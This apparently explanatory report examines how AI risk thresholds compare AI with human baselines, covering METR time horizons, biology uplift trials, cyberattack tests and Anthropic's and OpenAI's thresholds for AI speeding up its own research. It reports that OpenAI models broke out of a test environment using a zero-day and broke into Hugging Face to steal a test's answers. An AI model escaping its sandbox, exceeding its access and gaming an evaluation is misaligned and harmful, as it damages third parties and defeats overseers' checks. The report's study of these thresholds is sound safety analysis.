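| Total time for each side | Result |
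|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best AI |

The AI was thus at "twice human level" when both had two hours, but with 32 hours people did twice as well as the AI. The models could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they had results while the experts were still learning the problem, but people gained more from each extra hour.

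Each side split its 32 hours into several shorter attempts, and only the best one counted, so the human figure measures what a small group of experts could do working separately. The ratios also depend on the scoring scale, where zero was the quality of the program everybody started with and one was a strong solution by the test's designers. A different zero would have changed "four times" and "twice", but not who was ahead.

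Although the models of 2024 are long out of date, a threshold that compares AI and human scores still has to specify the time allowed. A defender who has to stop an intrusion the same afternoon may have less than two hours.

### Where people still lead

AI has since caught up on this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The models did less well where success was harder to check. In one task, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

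Anthropic's threshold for replacing its research staff requires both kinds of ability. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

METR has also begun to time people who work with AI. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

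That is nearly a factor of two, but everyone in the study had an AI model, so the study compares two models, not people with and without AI help. It also covers only one task, which has a clear measure of success. Someone whose work is mostly choosing what to try next might gain much less from switching models.

### A factor of two buys less than four months

Suppose a company decides that AI with a horizon of 200 hours would be dangerous and sets its threshold at 100 hours to be safe. At the pace METR reported in November, the company would have 3.6 months to respond. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer to publish, so part of that time would be gone before anybody outside knew. To get a year's notice, the company would have to set the threshold at 20 hours, a tenth of the dangerous level. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, 60 hours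 would have been low enough.

The measurement error is larger than the safety margin. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress. A company that measured an AI once and found a horizon just under the threshold would have little reason to think the AI was safely below it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

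The doublings also do not all represent the same gain in ability, though Lewis suggested they might. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by comparing the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks for AI with the time they take people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

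METR adds that an AI with twice the time horizon doesn't automate twice as much work. It may need help half as often, but the problems it leaves for people are likely to be harder. To estimate research speed-up from horizons, someone would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

### When AI beats people at every length

A time horizon compares an AI's success rate with a fixed rate rather than with people's success rate, which also falls as tasks get longer. Suppose people complete 90 percent of one-hour tasks, 60 percent of eight-hour tasks and 40 percent of 32-hour tasks. An AI with the same results is at human level at every length, yet its 50 percent horizon is between 8 and 32 hours. An AI that completed 95, 70 and 50 percent of these tasks would beat people at every length, but METR's method would give it a horizon of 32 hours,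 as if that were its limit.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate with people's at each task length instead. The horizon would then be the length at which people start to do better. By that measure, the second AI in the example has no horizon, or an infinite one. The proposal's weakness is its reliance on human success rates, which METR has played down because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. An AI may look superhuman merely because people gave up.

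The lead author of METR's method sees a good argument that an AI with full human generality would have an infinite horizon. If so, horizons must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling, and no fixed number of hours marks the arrival of human level. Because twice an infinite horizon is meaningless, a threshold set at a multiple of human level and stated in hours would stop working at about the point where AI overtook people. The lead author also doubts that a three-year horizon has a clear meaning, since people rarely spend three years on a project without talking to a manager or a colleague, while METR's tasks are all for one worker with no one to ask.

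### Criticisms and METR's replies

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam compares horizons projected from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best AI available in September, the projection was 26.7 hours, which would be 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes.

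The gap is too large to ignore, but its exact size isn't reliable. Naam projected the horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, rather than using METR measurements. The larger ratio also compares the best model anywhere with the models OpenAI's staff were using. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible.

METR accepts much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and it found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Training is another problem, because developers improve models through reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic rewards), which can use any task that a computer can mark. Models may therefore be at their best on the tasks that METR can score.

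In METR's defence, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messy tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The tasks in the November report that call for judgement address the criticism more directly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to a wider range of work, including driving and operating a computer by sight. Horizons grew exponentially in these areas too, but their lengths differed greatly. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours for software. A threshold in hours therefore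 has to specify the kind of work, and a long software horizon is weak evidence about dangers that depend on laboratory skills.

A third complaint is that METR timed too few people. Nguyen and Fithian count about four attempts per task, and for 29 percent of the tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. The METR study's lead author replies that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a twofold or threefold error in some of them hardly affects the growth rate the study set out to measure. ErnestScribbler's results support him.

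But this reply concerns how fast AI time horizons grow, while a danger threshold depends on how long they are. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as the relevant experts, horizons would still double every few months, but each would be twice as long as it should be. An AI would then seem to cross any threshold set in hours one doubling too early. Errors confined to the longest tasks would be worse, because they could also distort the growth rate. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the lead author, has pointed out that most of these tasks have no measured times, so METR could be wrong even about how much progress sped up in 2025.

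## Comparisons with novices and experts in biology and computer security

Companies that test for weapons risk ask whether an AI could help someone cause a disaster that they could not have caused before. They don't need to know whether the AI matches people in general. The person it helps may be a novice who gets closer to expert results with AI, or the leader of a competent team who no longer has to recruit a rare specialist.

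OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, sets two levels for each hazard, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new weapons, but none specifically for computer security.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | Human reference |
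|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" people make or obtain them, and use them | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
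| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat "without human intervention" | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second |
| OpenAI, computer security, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None |
| OpenAI, computer security, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | None, except that nobody guides the AI |

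OpenAI measures the help novices get against a baseline of the tools available in 2021. Similarly, Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is the AI models of 2023. Suppose a novice's chance of success was 1 percent with the tools of 2021, is 4 percent with today's best model and would be 5 percent with the next one. The next model would multiply the chance by 5 compared with 2021, but only by 1.25 compared with today.

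Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", and a multiple alone would not show how many more attempts succeed. Help that raises the success rate from 1 to 3 percent triples it but adds only 20 successes per 1,000 attempts, while going from 30 to 60 percent doubles the rate and adds 300.

Anthropic has also changed its reference group. In March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could greatly improve the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold for new weapons on May 26, explaining only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The current version refers to a well-funded team that lacks one specialist, and to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. An update in July changed the threshold for AI research but not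 those for weapons.

Testers can compare an AI with a specialist more easily than with a state programme, because they can give the AI and the specialist the same questions. But part of a specialist's value to a state programme may be judgement that no set of questions can measure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

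Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio between the success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If "significantly help" meant doubling a novice's chance of success, we can't tell from this trial, the largest public one of its kind, whether the models of mid-2025 had reached the threshold. A trial would need at least 500 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

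Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55 percent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that combined the tasks, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

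Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and tests of newer ones have often been much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned a hypothetical biological project, with no laboratory work, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it acknowledged that the sample was small and included one extreme result. This is too little evidence to rule out such help. The comparison with Kimi K3 also measures what Beam adds to AI that people already have, rather than to the tools of 2021.

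### Novices and specialists on written tests

AI helps novices far more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets. Ten of the novices had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific training and could program, to work either with AI or without it.

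Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so AI clearly more than doubled their accuracy. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI, so involving a novice could lower the score.

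Anthropic has used a multiple of this kind in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, without a statistical test. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift Anthropic found contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

Other tests compare AI only with experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. In three, the standard is roughly the score reached by the top fifth of experts. In the fourth, which covers unwritten know-how, it is the score obtained by always choosing the experts' most common answer. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates its score with every refusal counted as correct.

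| Test | Expert standard | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, 322 questions | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The 36 virologists who took the virology test averaged 22 percent, so Astra scored two and a half times as high as the average specialist. But test-takers get credit for a question only if they identify every true statement in a list of four to ten and no false ones, which magnifies small differences in accuracy. Someone who judges 80 percent of statements correctly will get a six-statement question right about 26 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, the figure is 53 percent, so a test-taker can score twice as high as an expert by making half as many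 mistakes.

Results on the other tests are mixed. Astra fell short of the standard that 19 scientists had set for published procedures, and its result on unwritten know-how depends entirely on 16 refusals. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, and says laboratory trials may change this conclusion.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI consulted outside experts to choose the scores that would cause concern, and Astra reached none of those scores. Nobody measured how well the experts could make these predictions themselves, so the limits have no human baseline.

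### Why the two kinds of test disagree

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on problems in their own specialties, according to a note by one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial (METR, 2026). Yet in that trial, held in the summer of 2025, novices who could use such models completed the core tasks no more often than novices who couldn't.

One reason is that a novice with eight weeks can find much of the same information online. AI users in the trial asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but both groups asked for the right materials at similar rates. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often wrong about the specific genetic sequences another task required, and a beginner would struggle to notice such errors. Much of the remaining difficulty was in handling equipment and avoiding contamination, which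 written advice can only partly teach. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The tests also measure different things by design. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes a "bottleneck assessment", which tests an ability that experts believe attackers lack, from a "threat simulation", in which people attempt a long stretch of the process. The virology test is a bottleneck assessment, so it is informative only if a lack of troubleshooting knowledge is what holds attackers back. The laboratory trial did not depend on that assumption, but so few people finished that its result was imprecise.

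The laboratory trial is a better guide than the tests against specialists to whether AI lets people with a basic science degree make known weapons. It is a poor guide to whether AI meets Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, because the team described in that threshold already includes people with PhDs who can do laboratory work. They lack specialist knowledge, so the tests against specialists are more relevant to that threshold, and trials with experienced biologists would be more relevant still.

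Machines may eventually do some of the manual work too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and that one model successfully wrote and ran a procedure for a laboratory robot. A novice with access to such a robot would need less manual skill, but someone would still have to obtain, supply and maintain the robot.

### A simulated company network

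In computer security, testers can safely have an AI carry out a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an intruder has to complete 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the results, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the attack would take an expert 10 hours or more.

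The first model to finish all 32 steps was a smaller advance than it seemed. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of its ten attempts. Three successes in ten rather than two is no evidence of a real difference. The expert estimate measures how long the job takes, not how often experts succeed, so it doesn't show whether three in ten is above or below human level.

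The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. As of May, no model had finished the institute's harder network, Cooling Tower.

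### How OpenAI reached its Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models reached the internet using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the security test they were taking.

Nolan (2026) reports in the business magazine Fortune that several safety advocates thought the models had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he also saw room for dispute, because the definition covers models that can build exploits (working methods of attack) for flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included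 the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had met the definition.

The breach alone can't show that a model could exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as many. But a model also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework lists attacks that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations, which supports the critics. Much then depends on how well defended the test environment and Hugging Face were.

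On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. OpenAI based this judgment on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not specifically mention the unreleased model. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

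Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during it.

The most important evidence came from attacks on real software in OpenAI's laboratory. Experts supervised the tests for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

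Outside tests were less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did, possibly because its browser and operating-system tests gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, or helper copies, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet.

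The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and released the model in September after judging the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The company is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

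### What a human reference adds, and what it misses

None of the main evidence for the Critical finding compared Astra with people, and the definition didn't require it to. Much of the dispute was about wording, such as "of all severity levels". A human reference would have given outsiders something more concrete to check, such as whether the model could break into the same systems as a named team of professional testers given a month. The biology thresholds have this advantage because they describe a kind of attacker, and researchers can recruit harmless stand-ins for those attackers to settle questions about wording by experiment.

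Comparison with people is also useful for assessing AI that assists attackers without replacing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for computer security. An AI that let one skilled criminal do the work of ten but still needed that criminal's direction would fall short of the Critical definition, though it would meet a threshold based on uplift.

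But a comparison with one expert doesn't measure what many copies can do. An AI that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. Five copies could make those attempts at the same time. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout Astra's first 29 hours on the browser, they would have put in 1,856 hours, about as many as one person works in 46 forty-hour weeks, though an hour of a subagent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

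Extra copies of an AI help less in biology than in computer security, at least for now, because they can't do a novice's physical work, and each attempt still needs materials and a laboratory. This difference may be why OpenAI's High threshold for computer security refers to whatever limits the scale of attacks rather than to a human group.

An AI's speed matters most when compared with the speed of defenders. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. If a company takes a week to install repairs, an expert who needs two weeks to turn the flaw into an attack will be too late, but an AI that needs 12 hours will have time to attack, even if its attack is no better than the expert's. The same AI could also help the software maker find the flaw first, and OpenAI had Astra write repairs for the flaws it discovered. The company still has to install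 those repairs before they protect it.

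## Twice the human pace of AI research: a threshold in use

AI companies can find out how much AI speeds up AI research from their own records of code, experiments and models, without volunteers or simulated networks. Anthropic's pace threshold relies on such records. It is the best-documented case of a company applying to itself a threshold that uses the word "double", and Anthropic declared in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

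### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. An AI would reach the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

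Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of the people who improve it. On April 2 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. It called the edit minor, although the two readings can differ greatly.

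Under the version in force since July 8, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. They must also improve twice as fast as in the fastest period, at least three model generations long, that Anthropic saw before AI was contributing much. It must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or computers, is a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. The definition no longer includes the years 2018 to 2024, so someone now has to decide when AI's contribution became significant.

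Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a company's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year. Together, these gains are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double pace contains two normal years of progress, so it is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples that year, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3).

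The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate because the easy discoveries were gone, and AI doubled it back to the old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. AI would account for half the progress, but Anthropic might expect the trend to stay level. The company wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

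Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log and analyse all critical work on AI development, run ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends much more for the industry, including controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, but says it can't commit to all of this alone. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a comparable model, it would delay development until it had a strong argument for safety.

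### OpenAI's assistant and its factor of five

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement as well as biology and computer security. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that would have taken in 2024 and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months.

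Critics have objected that these levels come too late and that nobody can measure them. The fivefold test is hard to defend as a warning, since three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the test is passed. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator. The superhuman scientist is supposed to be the leading indicator, but the framework includes no test for it.

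The High level has a different problem. No laboratory has ever given each of its researchers a skilled human assistant, so there is no record of how much faster the work would go. An assistant might save one researcher most of the day but be of little use to another whose job is deciding which experiment to run next.

### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

Researchers need computers to try out their ideas, so AI that makes them more productive speeds up only one of the things that progress depends on. A simple model, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, is

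rate of progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Labour here is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. Both are measured relative to an earlier year. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If compute stays the same and a is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of productivity, so researchers have to become four times as productive to double progress.

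| Weight of labour (a) | Progress if productivity doubles | Productivity needed to double progress | Productivity needed for fivefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 10 times | 214 times |

A company that took "double" to refer to productivity would therefore declare the threshold crossed when progress was only 20 to 60 percent faster. In a rough comparison based on the table, OpenAI's High level means a doubling of labour if an assistant is worth as much as the researcher it helps. That is well below Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's Critical level is far above it. The two companies could respond at very different times, even though both say they are watching for runaway AI research.

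Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds two steps. Computing power drives AI progress both through experiments and directly, by letting companies train bigger models. If the direct contribution grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Giving labour and experiments equal weight, she squares that figure and gets a four- to ninefold increase in what researchers get done. She then accounts for the easy discoveries running out after several months at the faster pace, which means that sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Her rough guess for late 2026 is a tenfold increase.

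Cotra's tenfold increase means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, though both that figure and people's estimates of their own productivity are very uncertain.

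A different model leads to a much less dramatic conclusion. Suppose half the work of AI research can't be sped up at all, for instance because it consists of waiting for training runs to finish. Speeding up the other half by a factor of s makes the whole

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

times as fast. With s at 10 that is 1.8 times, and with s at 1,000 it is 1.998. The total never exceeds twofold, and automation alone could never take a company past Anthropic's threshold, however good its AI became. In the Cobb–Douglas model there is no such limit, because enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computers.

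Real laboratories have bottlenecks, but these change over time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing most of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle behind the formula above. But a company can also use AI to review code, so review time is no longer fixed, though time spent waiting for experiments is harder to eliminate.

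### Forty-five times the code

According to Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic had earlier reported an increase of about eightfold for the second quarter. If the two figures are comparable, either Anthropic's engineers became more than five times as productive in three months or lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

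Even so, Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original work on time horizons, thinks the eightfold rise in code output is evidence of a large effect. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work that AI can't speed up, and each piece of research needs both in fixed proportion. They could then do at most twice as much research, and would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise is hard to explain under those assumptions. So either coding can partly replace the other work, or much of the new code isn't worth having. Kwa thinks it plausible that Anthropic's researchers were already more than twice as productive in the second quarter, but says that others at METR disagree.

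He also lists ways he could be wrong. AI may write code that is twice as long as a person's for the same job. Much of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Or researchers may just enjoy producing it. If 40 of every 45 lines are worth a tenth as much as a line from 2024, the 45-fold increase in code is a ninefold increase in value. If coding has half the weight in a researcher's work, productivity triples, and if labour has half the weight in progress, progress goes up by a factor of 1.7. These assumptions are guesses, but they show how the company could produce 45 times as much code and still not have reached the threshold of two.

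Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude is rating its own contribution.

If AI did 26 percent of the work and people did the other 74 percent as before, the total would be 1.35 times what people could do alone, well short of a doubling. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI that helps with work people still lead. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a laboratory may let Claude run hundreds of small experiments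 that no one would have paid a person to run, which raises Claude's share of the work but may hardly change the rate of progress.

Staff surveys have been the weakest evidence. A forum post by wunan discusses an Anthropic safety report in which heavy users of the company's AI estimated their own uplift. The median was twofold and the mean more than threefold, which suggests that a few people gave very high figures. Wunan doesn't believe the estimates, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools were older, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including the twelvefold figure.

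### Where to put the bend

Code and surveys measure the inputs to AI research, but Anthropic's threshold concerns the results, so the company tracks its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The claim that the index is rising twice as fast is easier to defend than the claim that it has doubled, because comparing two gains requires only that the steps on the scale be equal, not that the scale have a true zero. Lewis, who argues that the steps aren't equal, would still reject the comparison.

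The practical difficulty is deciding when the old pace ended. With the data available in spring 2026, around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the slope of the index after the bend was either 1.86 or 4.28 times the slope before it, depending on where the analyst put the bend. Suppose an index rises by one point a month for 15 months and then, solely because of one outstanding model, jumps eight points in two months. If the new era begins just before the jump, the pace has quadrupled. If it begins three months earlier, the index has gained 11 points in five months, and the pace has slightly more than doubled.

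The next release showed how unreliable such a slope can be. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above that line, which put it less than a month ahead of the old trend. Anthropic's policy requires three model generations for measuring the old pace, which protects against this kind of accident, but it has no similar requirement for the new pace.

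### From "very low" to "met"

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes.

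METR (2026) published its review in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6 percent of the sample. METR's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but overlooked the possibility that AI might speed it up substantially long before that. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons, including its tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

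The next Risk Report appeared on August 14 and covered the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and put the risk at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a computer-security blogger, found Anthropic noticeably less confident than before, because the best task-based tests no longer had room for models to improve. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that scores on one test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers rose from 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, had scored only 50.3 percent, so either the test is noisy or newer models don't always do better at it.

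*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it made a measurement within 2 percent of the threshold look comfortably below it.

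METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By then the models were almost four months old. If progress was running at double pace, more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace had taken place between the date Anthropic's report described and the publication of METR's outside review.

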